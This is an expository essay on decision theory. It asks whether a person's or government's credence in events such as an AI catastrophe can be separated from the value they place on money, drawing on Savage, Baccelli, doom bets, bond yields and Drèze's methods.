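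The ascetic Smith satisfies the fourth postulate, since changing the prize never changes which event he prefers to bet on. Baccelli uses this to show that the third and fourth postulates are independent. The ascetic's bets yield a consistent ranking of events, but that ranking places his wife's death below impossible events, so no probabilities can represent it.

In both of these versions, the decision theorist would at least discover that something was wrong, because the bets either contradict each other or imply an absurdity. In the other two, the decision theorist would see no sign of a problem.

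Smith thinks his wife has a one in two chance of dying in an operation she is considering. If she dies, he will enjoy everything half as much, so he is indifferent between $50 if she lives and $100 if she dies. All his other bets fit the same two-to-one ratio, and he satisfies all of Savage's postulates. A theorist following Savage's method would tell Mrs. Smith that her husband puts her risk of death at one in three, and she might agree to the operation because of that error.

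Suppose Smith would be so devastated by his wife's death that he would no longer care about anything, including money. He would pay nothing for a bet on her death, however large the prize, and his preferences would still satisfy all the postulates. A theorist inferring his beliefs from his choices would conclude that he is certain she will survive.

### Events that are null because nothing matters there

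Smith would be so devastated by his wife's death that he would not care what he got afterwards, so Savage counts her death as a null event. His theorem gives every null event a probability of zero. But an event can make no difference to someone's preferences for two reasons. She may think it will not happen, which Baccelli calls *cognitively null*. Or she may think it could happen but not care what she gets if it does, which he calls *conatively null*, from an old term for the mind's capacity to want things. An event with zero probability adds nothing to the expected utility of any option, and an event whose outcomes she values equally adds the same amount to every option, so neither affects her choices.

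Baccelli gives the example of an expert on her own country's election. She believes that one candidate will win, but thinks he would be so disastrous for the country that no payment would matter to her if he did. A foreigner who inferred her forecast from her bets would conclude that she gave him no chance. In AI policy, extinction is the obvious event of this kind. A government that placed no bets on it might be certain that it won't happen, or might have no use for winnings if it did.

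If null events were the only difficulty, much of Savage's result would still hold. Suppose a woman bets on three events, one of them null, and treats the other two as equally likely. Savage assigns those two a probability of one half each, but her bets would also fit 30% each, with 40% for the null event, or 5% each, with 90% for it. Her bets would still show that the two are equally likely, but not how likely either is.

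The example of the downhearted Smith rules out even this. Once the value of money may differ between events that do matter, an observer cannot infer that one event is more probable than another, or that two are equally probable. Baccelli concludes that the only useful claim an observer can safely make is that a person gives a probability above zero to any event that is not null for her, meaning that some preference of hers depends on what she gets there. She must also give any null event a probability below 100%, since otherwise she would be certain that nothing mattered and would be indifferent between all acts, which the fifth postulate rules out.

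A state that sets aside money to recover from an AI disaster must think such a disaster is possible. But the reserve doesn't show whether the state considers the disaster more likely than a war, even if it has set aside the same amount for each.

### Describing the outcomes more fully

Savage replied to Aumann as he had about the picnic, by describing the outcomes more fully. On this view, Smith receives either "$50 and my wife is alive" or "$50 and my wife is dead", rather than just "$50", so it is not surprising that he values them differently. The cautious Smith no longer violates the fourth postulate, and the ascetic Smith no longer violates the third, because those postulates compare the value of the same outcome in different states, and no outcome now occurs in both.

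This reply makes sense because if the description of an outcome includes everything a person cares about, it's hard to see how the state could make the outcome better or worse. Baccelli suspects that many philosophers neglect state-dependent utility because they find this way of describing outcomes attractive.

One of his two objections is that the fuller descriptions create impossible acts, as they did with the swim where there was no water. No option could give Smith "$50 and my wife is alive" in every state, so Smith's behaviour, which was supposed to be the source of the evidence, cannot show how he ranks that act.

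The other objection is that the strategy makes Savage's third and fourth postulates impossible to violate, though he presented them as conditions that a person's preferences might or might not meet. Whenever a preference varies with the state, the theorist simply adds the state to the description of the outcome. Yet some people plainly do value money differently in different circumstances. Economists who study insurance, for example, routinely assume that its value depends on a person's health, and they need a theory in which that can be true.

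Describing outcomes more fully does not prevent this rescaling either. Even if Smith could rank all the impossible acts, an observer could still multiply his credence in each state by a number and divide the value of the fuller outcomes in that state by the same number, without changing the preferences they imply. A defender of Savage will say that a fuller outcome must have the same value in every state, because its description already includes everything about the state that matters to Smith. That may well be true, and it is more plausible for "$50 and my wife is alive" than for "$50", but it is still an assumption about what Smith values that his choices do not establish.

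### Whether one description is the true one

Another reply is that the algebra is right but does not matter. On this view, if two descriptions of a person predict the same choices, neither can be more correct, so we may as well use the simple one, in which utility does not depend on the state.

Baccelli grants most of what this reply says about prediction. Some decision theorists don't try to separate probability from utility. They work with the product of the two for each outcome in each state, which is enough to predict many kinds of behaviour. He adds that in some settings where people interact over time, the choice of description can affect the predictions. But predicting how her husband would bet doesn't answer Mrs. Smith's question, which was what he thinks her chances are. Descriptions that put them at one half and at two thirds are not equally good answers to that. Citizens are in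 her position when they want to know whether their officials privately expect a catastrophe, so that they can decide how worried to be.

He also does not accept that simplicity favours state-independent utility. Simplicity is a reasonable defence of an assumption that a theory needs and that the evidence only roughly supports. In the cases of the devastated and downhearted Smiths, however, choices provide no evidence either way, and economists do without the assumption whenever they are not trying to measure beliefs.

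Karni and Schmeidler pick out a single probability by adopting the convention that an extra dollar is worth the same in every state at the person's current level of wealth. The downhearted Smith gives his wife a 1/2 chance of dying, but a dollar would be worth half as much to him in grief, so the convention gives a probability of 1/3 that she dies. Suppose he considers an investment that gains $60 if she lives and loses $100 if she dies. On his own credence, he expects to lose $20 on average. He invests anyway, because a loss suffered in grief counts for half as much, and 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 50 = 5. An economist who used 1/3 would calculate an average gain of about $7 and correctly predict that he invests. Karni and Schmeidler say that this probability need not represent what the decision-maker believes. It can also change when his wealth does, even if he has learned nothing new about the event.

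Whether there is a further fact about Smith's credence depends on what credences are. The philosopher Edward Elliott, in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, distinguishes two positions. Constructivists hold that probabilities only describe patterns in someone's preferences, so descriptions that yield the same preferences do not differ in any meaningful way. Realists hold that credences are psychological states that exist independently of preferences and help to cause them. Elliott is a realist, but he does not think that every difference between two descriptions is psychological, and he proposes a test for identifying those that are.

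Elliott starts with an example from the philosopher Lyle Zynda. If we multiply all of a person's credences by 9 and add 1, so that they run from 1 to 10, we can adjust the rule for combining them with utilities so that it yields the same preferences. Elliott compares this to measuring length. On the metre scale, the length of a whole is the sum of the lengths of its parts. If we replace each length with 10 raised to the power of that length, the number for the whole is the product of the numbers for its parts. Both scales represent the same lengths, using different numbers and arithmetic.

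Under Elliott's test, two theories describe the same psychology if each keeps credences and utilities as separate factors and a fixed rule converts every number in one into a number in the other. Zynda's scale passes because a credence of 0.2 always becomes 2.8. The state-dependent descriptions fail because no fixed rule can convert the same utility into two different numbers. In the simple description of the woman betting on the weather, $100 has a utility of 1 whatever the weather. In the description where she thinks snow is 33.3% likely, $100 has a utility of 1 when it is dry and 0.5 when it snows. Elliott allows that more contrived ways of matching the two theories may exist, but he doubts that any would make sense as psychology.

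He reaches a similar conclusion about descriptions that involve attitudes to risk. Someone who bets as if snow were 20% likely might have a credence of 10% but give a 10% chance the weight of a 20% one. On the standard interpretation, she differs psychologically from someone who has a credence of 20% and weights chances at face value, even though they make the same bets.

If Elliott is right, an official who thinks catastrophe 10% likely really differs from one who thinks it 1% likely but would value money more if it happened. His test takes both psychologies as given, so it does not show which one a given official has, and the official's choices fit both.

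Constructivists can avoid this ignorance because they treat a belief as only a summary of choices. But they then have to give up the claim that usually prompts the question, which is that a government refuses to slow AI because it does not believe the warnings. That claim treats the belief as a cause of the refusal, not a summary of it.

Baccelli quotes Teddy Seidenfeld and colleagues, who called state-independent utility "ineffable in Savage's language of preference over acts". The case of Mr. Smith shows why. To find out whether $50 would be worth as much to him if his wife died as if she lived, an observer would have to let him choose between the two situations, but a bet only lets him choose what he receives in each.

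## What bets and market prices on catastrophe reveal

Extinction is the extreme case of state-dependent utility, because a dollar paid afterwards is worth nothing to anyone. A ticket that pays $1 million if humanity dies out is therefore worthless to a buyer, whether they put the probability of extinction at 90% or at one in a billion. Selling the ticket doesn't reveal someone's beliefs either, because the seller keeps the money and no buyer could ever collect. If a prediction market offered this contract, sellers would push the price close to zero whatever they believed.

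### Paying the pessimist first

The usual fix is for the optimist to pay at the start and for the pessimist to repay more if the world survives. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who fears that it will destroy humanity. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for consumer prices, if AI that does not share human aims has not ended the world before 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). The world does not count as ended while any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth".

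The break-even point takes one line of algebra. Suppose a borrower receives $1 now and repays R dollars after T years if the world survives. Let r be the rate at which he discounts later money, after inflation, and p his credence that the world ends first. The repayment costs him (1 − p) × R ÷ (1 + r)^T in today's terms. He gains from the deal when that is less than $1, which means

**p > 1 − (1 + r)^T ÷ R**

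Here R is 2 and T is 13. The minimum credence depends heavily on the discount rate:

| Borrower's discount rate, after inflation | Credence above which he gains |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 2.5% | 31% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | None: he gains at any credence |

A borrower who discounts future money at 5.5% a year would accept $100 now in exchange for repaying about $200 in 13 years, even if he were certain that the world would survive. Taking the bet can reflect both his credence in catastrophe and his impatience, so an observer needs to know one to infer the other.

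Two other things lower the threshold. A borrower who thinks there is one chance in ten that the debt will never be repaid needs a credence of only 23% at the 2.5% rate. Repayment will also hurt him less if the world survives because AI went well and made everyone rich. If each repaid dollar is worth 80 cents to him, that alone lowers the threshold to 14%. Paying the pessimist first accounts for money being worthless after a catastrophe, but inferring his credence from the bet still requires assuming that money is worth the same in the surviving world as it is today.

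Yudkowsky wrote under Caplan's post that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his. He said he asked for the bet to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning ability" on the side of human survival, and he cautioned that it did not necessarily reflect a strong view about the date. Applying the formula to this bet would therefore mean inferring his beliefs from a choice that, by his account, he made largely for other reasons.

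In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan reports a later bet on the same terms with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and owes $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here on 1 January 2030. Because this bet started later, the same doubling implies a higher interest rate, for example about 10.4% a year over seven years. At that rate, a borrower who discounts at 2.5% would need a credence of about 41% that the world will end before repayment is due. That would be stronger evidence of alarm than Yudkowsky's bet, but still only to an observer who knows the borrower's discount rate and why he agreed.

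Commenting on the 2017 bet, the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, and whether he would have to repay his mortgage if the world ended. He would not, which further weakens the inference from the bet to the bettors' beliefs. A pessimist who can borrow from a bank for 13 years at 2.5% above inflation should turn down Caplan's loan at 5.5% however sure he is of doom, because the bank will not collect after extinction either. His refusal would therefore set no upper limit on his credence. Likewise, the bonds Caplan could have bought instead pay nothing if the world ends, so he does better lending to Yudkowsky than holding any bond that yields less than 5.5%, whatever he thinks of the danger. Caplan described the deal as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level.

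Governments routinely sell 30-year bonds, taking money now and promising to repay it if the world still exists. Nobody concludes from this that government officials expect the world to end.

### A bet that both sides can collect

When a dispute about AI does not involve extinction, both sides may be able to collect on an ordinary bet. In August 2026, two groups bet on whether US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will, and the economist Benjamin Moll and one other staked $240,000 that it will not.

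The two sides break even at a probability of 60 ÷ 300, or 20%, only if a dollar is worth the same to them whether or not fast growth happens. Suppose fast growth would double a sceptic's consumption and so halve the value to him of an extra dollar. His break-even probability is then one third, so he would expect to gain by betting against fast growth even if he gave it a 30% chance, since 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 240 × 0.5 = 6. An observer who treated the odds as a measure of his beliefs would wrongly conclude that he gave it less than a 20% chance.

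The odds a bettor considers fair can differ from his degree of belief, even when payment poses no problem. A bettor who enjoys the publicity or wants to be seen backing his opinions will accept worse odds than his beliefs alone would justify.

### From interest rates to beliefs about AI

If every loan lapses at the end of the world, then widespread fear of the end should make people readier to borrow and less willing to lend, which would push up interest rates. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) bases a forecasting method on this idea. The paper defines "transformative" AI as AI that changes human life at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and considers two cases. In one, the AI is aligned, meaning it does what people want, and global growth rises above 30% a year. In the other, the AI is unaligned and causes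 human extinction.

They argue that real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, should rise in both cases. People who expect to be far richer later have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. The simplest version of the argument uses a formula named after Frank Ramsey, the same Ramsey who worked out how to infer beliefs from choices:

**real interest rate = impatience + annual probability of extinction + γ × expected growth**

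γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people grow richer. When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar. With γ at 1, impatience at 1% and growth at 2%, the real interest rate is 3%. If investors expected permanent 30% growth instead, the rate would rise to 31%. If they thought humanity had a 30% chance of dying out within 30 years, spread evenly over that time, the 30-year rate would rise by about 1.2 percentage points.

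In the blog post that became the paper, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely within that time, because markets are good at pooling information, or markets badly underestimate how soon it will come.

Both kinds of transformative AI would raise real interest rates, so a low rate is evidence against both. But the highest probability of extinction consistent with a given rate depends on assumptions about growth and patience, which can't be tested using the rate alone. Suppose the 30-year real rate is 2%. If investors were perfectly patient and expected no growth, the whole 2% could reflect fear of extinction, which implies a 45% chance of extinction over the 30 years. If they instead expected growth of 1.5% and γ were 1, only half a percentage point would be left, which implies a 14%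 chance.

Some evidence links growth to interest rates. Chow and colleagues found that higher real rates tended to precede faster growth, using yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. They found similar results for 89 countries over about 30 years using forecasters' inflation expectations. Nobody can run the same kind of test for extinction, so the extinction half of the argument rests on theory and on studies of how people save when they face a higher risk of death.

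The growth half has critics too. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth can take different forms. If growth brings products that nobody can buy today, such as a cure for ageing, a dollar may be worth more in the richer future than it is now, and people would save for it, lowering interest rates. Uncertainty can lower rates as well, because people who do not know whether AI will enrich or ruin them may save more. If these effects were strong enough, rates could be low even if investors took transformative AI very seriously.

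### What happened when new models came out

In *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at changes in interest rates instead of their level. If investors learn something about the future of AI when a new AI model is released, long-term bond yields should move around that date. Yields fell around these releases, whereas Chow and colleagues would expect good news about AI to raise them. Andrews and Farboodi first concluded that, under a simple economic model, investors had lowered their expectations of growth, their estimate of existential risk, or both.

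The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* covers 30 AI release dates from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Bond yields at some maturities fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. To test whether chance could explain this, the economists compared the results with those from 5,000 sets of dates drawn at random within each year. After they adjusted for the number of bonds tested, the fall was statistically significant over a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, but not over 30.

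They also sorted the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. Yields fell significantly after the 17 releases where the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier, and barely changed after the 13 where it moved later.

A change in bond yields reveals little about which belief has changed. With γ at 2, the effect of the average release fits a fall of 0.049 percentage points in expected annual growth equally as well as a fall of 0.098 points in the annual probability of an extreme outcome, meaning either extinction or a world so abundant that money no longer matters. Over 30 releases, the fall in probability would total 2.93 points. If this explained the whole effect, investors must have started in 2022 with an annual probability of at least 2.93%, or roughly a 59% chance of an extreme outcome over 30 years, which seems unlikely.

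Andrews and Farboodi can rule out changing fears of extinction as the only cause of the changes in yields, though not as a partial cause. An ordinary Treasury bond and an inflation-linked one that mature on the same day are both worthless if humanity is extinct by then, so a change in the probability of extinction multiplies both prices by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. But the ratio rose at long maturities, so something else must also have affected yields.

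There are several possible explanations for what remains. Investors may expect AI to shift income from people who buy bonds to people who own shares, or to enrich wealthy households that save most of what they gain. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, propose that good news about AI improves the government's finances and so makes its debt safer, which would allow yields to fall while investors expect more growth. Andrews and Farboodi found little movement in the price of insurance against a US default, which counts somewhat against this, but they add that they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. A further complication is that yields fell after releases of closed models but rose after releases of models whose weights anyone can download (Björkegren 2025, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*).

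Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from these falls in yields. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No", presumably because belief in transformative AI should have raised yields. Andrews and Farboodi now say that investors do take the possibility seriously, because bonds with no direct connection to AI respond to news about it. Their conclusion is easier to support because it depends only on there being a response, and not on a full model for inferring beliefs from yields, as the first does.

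### Ross's recovery theorem

In 2015 the economist Stephen Ross proposed a way to separate investors' credences from the value they place on money, using prices alone. In the simplest case the economy is either normal or in a slump each year. Suppose traders can buy a claim that pays $1 next year if the economy is then normal, and another that pays $1 if it is in a slump. With invented prices:

| Economy today | Price of $1 next year if normal | Price of $1 next year if in a slump |
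|---|---|---|
| Normal | $0.9025 | $0.0950 |
| Slump | $0.2375 | $0.4750 |

In a normal year, a guaranteed dollar next year costs $0.9975, and the claim that pays only in a slump makes up 9.5% of that price. Traders call this 9.5% a *risk-neutral probability*. It gives fair odds for betting on a slump, but it would equal the investors' credence only if they valued a dollar equally in a slump and in a normal year. In general, each price is a credence multiplied by the value of a dollar in that state, so the four prices are not enough to determine both the credences and the values.

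Ross reduced the unknowns with an assumption. He supposed that the value of a future dollar depends only on a fixed discount factor d, on how much people want money in the state they are in, and on how much they will want it in the state they reach. Let w be the value of a dollar in normal times relative to its value in a slump. Because the probabilities leading out of each state must add up to one, the prices have to satisfy two equations:

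- 0.9025 + 0.0950 × w = d
- 0.2375 + 0.4750 × w = d × w

The equations have one solution with a positive w, in which w is 0.5 and d is 0.95. A dollar is worth twice as much in a slump as in normal times, and the probability of moving from normal times into a slump is 0.095 ÷ (0.95 × 2), or 5%. The Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees a single positive solution for any number of states, provided that the economy can eventually get from each state to every other.

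Preferences generally fix only the product of credence and value. Ross's method separates the two by assuming that investors' valuation of future money has no martingale component. *Misspecified Recovery* (Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman, 2016) shows that if this component is present, the calculation still produces a set of probabilities, but they differ from investors' beliefs because they also reflect part of investors' attitude to long-term risk.

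Suppose investors think a slump has a 2% chance of following a normal year. The invented prices would result if investors valued a dollar at the onset of a slump about five times as much as a dollar in continued normal times, perhaps because a new slump permanently damages their incomes, while in a slump already under way the ratio was only two. Ross's method would still return 5%. The analyst could not detect the error from the prices and would have to know beforehand whether investors' valuations take the form Ross assumed. Borovička and colleagues point out that many standard models of asset prices contain the extra component.

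The theorem also doesn't cover extinction, since no economy returns from it and no claim pays there. The probability of extinction instead becomes part of the discount factor, d. A d of 0.95 fits investors who expect no extinction and discount the future by 5% a year, but it fits equally well if they discount by 3% and think humanity has a 2% chance of dying out each year.

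## What further evidence separates belief from value

Bets and prices determine only the product of a person's credence in an outcome and the value they place on it, so an observer who wants the credence alone needs other evidence. The simplest is the person's own answer when asked how likely the outcome is. Researchers have also used preferences among imagined situations and choices of acts that change the odds. An observer of governments can compare their decisions on several policy measures with different costs.

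### Asking for the probability

An observer can estimate how likely an official thinks an AI catastrophe is by asking her to compare it with events of known probability. If she says a catastrophe by 2040 is less likely than drawing the one red ball from an urn of 20 balls, but more likely than drawing the one red ball from an urn of 50, her credence lies between 2% and 5%. She wins nothing on either event, so her answer doesn't depend on what a dollar would be worth to her after a catastrophe. The method works even for extinction, where bets reveal nothing.

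Baccelli traces this approach to writers such as Koopman in 1940 and Good in 1950, who took judgements of comparative likelihood as their basic data. Economists usually prefer to infer beliefs from preferences, and one reason he gives is that they want the beliefs a person is ready to act on. A minister might answer "5%" because an expert panel said so, but never let the figure influence a budget.

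Paying for accuracy seems to solve this. Under the quadratic scoring rule, a forecaster who reports a probability r receives a prize multiplied by 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and by 1 − r² if it does not. Someone who values money equally in both cases does best by reporting her true credence. But the payment turns the question back into a bet. If an extra dollar is worth m times as much to her in a catastrophe as it is otherwise, her best report is

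**r = (p × m) ÷ (p × m + 1 − p)**

If her credence is 10% and m is one quarter, her best report is 2.7%. If m is 4, the same credence makes her best report 31%. If the event is extinction, m is zero, so her best report is zero whatever she believes.

The penalty for a small lie is also very small. The expected loss from a false report is the square of the error times the prize. If the prize is $10,000, an official who thinks catastrophe 10% likely and reports 5% loses $25 on average, assuming a dollar is worth the same to her in every outcome. She probably has much more than that at stake in what the public hears.

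Officials have reasons to overstate or understate a risk. An agency that wants a larger budget gains from a high estimate. A government that has decided against regulation gains from a low one, because people would ask why it was not acting on a high one. It may also want to avoid alarming investors or weakening its negotiating position. A forecast that an official wrote privately before the government chose its policy is therefore better evidence than a press statement, and so is a statement that goes against the speaker's interest. If a government that refuses to regulate admits to a 10% risk, its true estimate is unlikely to be much lower.

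### Preferences among imagined situations

An observer can also ask what someone would choose if the odds were different. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, imagine a football fan who can watch a game in an open stadium or on television at home. Suppose he would go to the stadium only if the forecast put the chance of rain below 10%. At 10% the two options balance, so compared with watching at home, being in the stadium in the rain must be nine times as bad for him as being there in dry weather is good. If he sets off before hearing any forecast, an observer who knows his cut-off can conclude that he thinks rain less than 10% likely.

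The cut-off helps because it uses the forecaster's probability instead of the fan's. Karni and Schmeidler build a theorem on this idea, with two rankings:

1. The person ranks ordinary acts, such as going to the stadium whatever the weather. This ranking gives a number w(x, s) for each outcome x in each state s, in which credence and utility are still multiplied together.
2. He also ranks lotteries over pairs of outcome and state, such as a 15% chance of "in the stadium while it rains" and an 85% chance of "in the stadium in nice weather". Each lottery specifies the chance of rain, so his own opinion about the weather plays no part. This ranking gives a utility u(x, s), which may depend on the state.

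Under a consistency axiom, if two lotteries differ only in what happens when it rains, he must rank them as he ranks the two acts that differ in the same way. Within each state, w and u then match except for a constant and a scale factor. Dividing the scale factors by their total gives his credences.

Asking about a stipulated probability can distinguish the two officials who made identical decisions about a reserve fund, A with a credence of 10% in the catastrophe and B with a credence of 1%. Suppose an observer tells both to imagine that the chance is one half, and asks how much money in the safe state they would give up for $10 million in the catastrophe. A says $10 million and B says $110 million, so m, the relative value of money in the catastrophe, is 1 for A and 11 for B. Their real decisions showed that the odds of catastrophe times m equal 1/9 for each of them. Dividing by m gives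 odds of 1 to 9 for A and 1 to 99 for B, which are credences of 10% and 1%.

Wakker (1987), in *Subjective Probabilities for State Dependent Continuous Utility*, credits Karni, Schmeidler and Vind with showing in 1983 that preferences under one supposed probability distribution are enough to recover a person's actual probabilities. Baccelli reports a later proof that they are not. Suppose an observer tells A to imagine that catastrophe has a probability of one half, but she still answers from her own view that it is 10% likely. She will offer only $1.1 million for the $10 million. The observer will conclude that a dollar in a catastrophe is worth a ninth as much to her as a dollar otherwise, and therefore that her credence is 50%, the figure he told her to imagine. Her answers identify her beliefs only if she adopts the supposed odds, and no ranking made under those odds can show that she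 has.

Karni and Schmeidler's theorem therefore also requires the fan to compare lotteries that give rain different chances, and even to compare "in the stadium when it rains" with "at home when the sun is shining". They concede that it is hard to imagine an actual situation in which anyone makes that choice.

Baccelli develops this into an objection. Someone with a single set of beliefs judges all her options by those beliefs, so she never faces a choice between one option under one set of beliefs and another option under a conflicting set. He calls these comparisons "impossible choices". For example, a cabinet might prefer "no catastrophe, and second place in AI" to "catastrophe, and first place", but nobody can offer it that choice.

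He nonetheless defends the method. He argues that when a person has no influence over an event, choices alone cannot provide a complete solution, because some descriptions that differ in credence fit exactly the same choices. He also sees an advantage over asking for the credence outright, since part of the data still consists of real choices and the result therefore has some connection with what the person would do. But an official with reasons to hide her credence could also give false answers about imagined situations, and she may be just as reluctant to say what a death is worth.

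The method also distinguishes null events that someone thinks impossible from those after which nothing would matter to her. If she is indifferent between all payments even when she imagines that the event has happened, it is the second kind, and her credence in it remains unknown.

But imagined situations can still show how bad someone thinks extinction would be. An observer could ask the two invented governments, which have the same p × L of $4 trillion but credences of 2% and 5%, for the most they would pay to cut a known risk of extinction from 2% to 1%. The first would pay $2 trillion and the second $0.8 trillion, which is 1% of L in each case. The observer can then divide $4 trillion by each L to recover the credences. This calculation combines an imagined choice with real decisions about measures that make extinction less likely.

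### Acts that change the odds

Karni and Schmeidler defended their imagined lotteries by pointing to real decisions that resemble them. A traveller who cancels a flight because of bad weather and goes by land changes his chances of surviving the trip, and so reveals a preference between two lotteries that give the same state different probabilities. A government reveals the same kind of preference when it adopts a safety measure that changes its country's chances.

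In Savage's framework, an agent's influence over the events he bets on is a nuisance. Baccelli illustrates the problem with an example from Drèze. An observer who wants to know how good an archer thinks he is offers him $100 if he misses a target. The archer can miss on purpose, so his eagerness to accept is little evidence of how confident he is in his aim. Economists call this problem moral hazard.

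Anscombe and Aumann assumed that people do not mind whether the roulette wheel spins before or after the horse race. But if a wheel will decide whether an archer wins money for hitting or for missing, he wants it to spin before he shoots, so he knows which to aim for. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, explains that Drèze's early model treated such a preference as evidence that a person believes he can influence the event.

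In a 2018 paper, Drèze gives a simpler account in which the observer can see the acts. A sailor plans to cross from Bermuda to the Azores as a storm builds. He may cross safely, suffer minor damage in the storm, or lose his mast in it. He can sail alone or take a volunteer crew, who would make losing the mast less likely.

For example, suppose the sailor thinks that in a storm he has a 40% chance of losing the mast if he sails alone and a 10% chance with a crew. A dollar would be worth twice as much to him after losing the mast as after minor damage. The observer knows none of this and offers him bonuses that depend on what happens in the storm.

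| Bonus | Value to him if he sails alone | Value to him with a crew |
|---|---|---|
| $100 whatever the damage | 140 | 110 |
| $50 if he loses the mast, $100 if the damage is minor | 100 | 100 |

The crew changes the value of the first bonus because the crew changes his chance of being in the state where money matters more. The second bonus has the same value either way, which can only happen if $50 after losing the mast is worth as much to him as $100 after minor damage. So the observer needs to find the bonus whose value does not depend on the crew.

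A coin toss can test whether the bonus adds the same value to sailing alone as to sailing with a crew. On one plan, the sailor goes alone with the bonus if the coin lands heads, and with a crew but no bonus if it lands tails. On the other, he goes with a crew and the bonus on heads, and alone without the bonus on tails. He is indifferent between the plans exactly when the bonus adds the same value either way, a property Drèze calls *strong separability*. The observer needs to know that the crew reduces the danger, but not by how much.

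The observer can then infer the sailor's credences from ordinary bets. If he sails alone, the sailor is indifferent between a bet that pays $75 if he loses the mast and one that pays $100 if the damage is minor. A dollar is worth twice as much to him if he loses the mast, so the $75 counts as $150. He therefore puts the odds of losing the mast at 100 to 150, a 40% chance. The same kind of bet, conditional on taking a crew, shows that he puts the chance at 10% with a crew. The observer also learns that he thinks a crew cuts the risk by three quarters.

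This separates credence from value in every state only if the available acts can shift the probability of every state. The sailor's crew cannot affect whether he meets the storm, so it gives the observer no evidence of what a dollar is worth to him after a safe crossing. Drèze fills this gap with information. Tomorrow's weather report will change the sailor's estimate of the chance of a storm, and the weather office supplies the probability of each report. Suppose that a good report and a bad one are equally likely. The observer looks for a bonus that the sailor would value the same whether it applied only after a good report or only after a bad one. If adding $125 for a safe crossing to the earlier bonus achieves this, then $125 in that state is worth as much to him as $100 after minor damage. Combining acts with information therefore lets the observer separate credence from value in every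 state, which neither would allow alone.

Drèze says the conditions for complete identification are unlikely to hold in many or even most situations. He presents them to show what separating probability from value requires, and adds that combining acts with information makes the conditions much easier to meet.

His result also assumes that the value of money in a given state does not depend on the act that preceded it. A government could easily violate this assumption. It may mind a catastrophe more if it refused to act than if it took precautions, because in the first case voters will blame it. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, show that someone can coherently care about what would have happened under another decision. In their example, a judge setting bail gives more weight to the harm that bail causes than to the crime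 it prevents. The sailor's test would not work for someone with such preferences.

Karni's version relies on *constant-utility bets*, whose payments exactly offset the good or bad effects of whatever happens. Suppose a man holds insurance that would make him indifferent between having a heart attack and staying healthy. Learning that his cholesterol is high would not change how he ranks diets, because he would judge them only by how unpleasant they are. An observer can identify the bet from this lack of response and use it to fix the scale of utility across states. But few people would accept any sum as full compensation for their own death. Drèze requires only that the gain from a bonus be equal across states, partly because he wanted a method that could cover life insurance and dangerous jobs.

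Karni also explains why the true credence matters even if one only wants to predict behaviour. When people can influence an event, two descriptions of their beliefs and values that fit their present choices equally well may lead to different predictions after new information arrives. An insurer who has ascribed the wrong credence to a client might then offer a revised policy that the client accepts but that no longer gives him enough reason to take care.

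A government considering an AI safety measure is in the sailor's position, with the measure corresponding to the crew and new research on the danger to the weather report. But nobody can ask a cabinet to settle national policy by tossing a coin for bonuses. For extinction, the test fails even in principle, because it relies on payments made afterwards, when nobody would be alive to receive them.

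Koch and colleagues mention a more practical kind of choice, in which a budget can pay for a policy in only one of two cities whose populations live in different conditions. Both cities exist whatever officials decide, so their choice reveals how much they value the policy's gain in each city, not which city's situation they would prefer. An observer of AI policy could use similar evidence. A government that must choose between a flood barrier and an AI safety programme is comparing a gain whose probability engineers have estimated with one whose probability is in dispute.

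### Comparing several measures

One refusal puts an upper limit on p × e × L. An observer who also finds a measure that the government accepted can add a lower limit. Suppose a government accepts a $10 billion measure that it expects to cut the probability of catastrophe by 2%, and refuses a $1 trillion measure that it expects to cut it by 20%. Dividing each cost by the efficacy gives the limits:

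- Accepted: p × L is more than $10 billion ÷ 0.02 = $0.5 trillion
- Refused: p × L is at most $1 trillion ÷ 0.20 = $5 trillion

The government's credence then depends on the value it places on the harm:

| Value placed on the harm (L) | Range for the credence (p) |
|---|---|
| $200 trillion | 0.25% to 2.5% |
| $20 trillion | 2.5% to 25% |

The two ranges meet at only one point. An observer who did not know the correct value of L could say only that the credence was between 0.25% and 25%.

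More decisions would narrow the limits on p × L. If the government also accepted a $150 billion measure with an efficacy of 10%, p × L would have to exceed $1.5 trillion, and the range for p at the higher value of L would shrink to 0.75% to 2.5%. But any number of such decisions could at most determine the product p × L, not p or L individually.

These calculations also have to use the government's own estimates of how much each measure would cut the risk. If the government thought the accepted measure would cut the risk by 10% instead of 2%, and the refused one by 5% instead of 20%, the limits on p × L would be $0.1 trillion and $20 trillion. At the higher value of L, p could then be anywhere from 0.05% to 10%.

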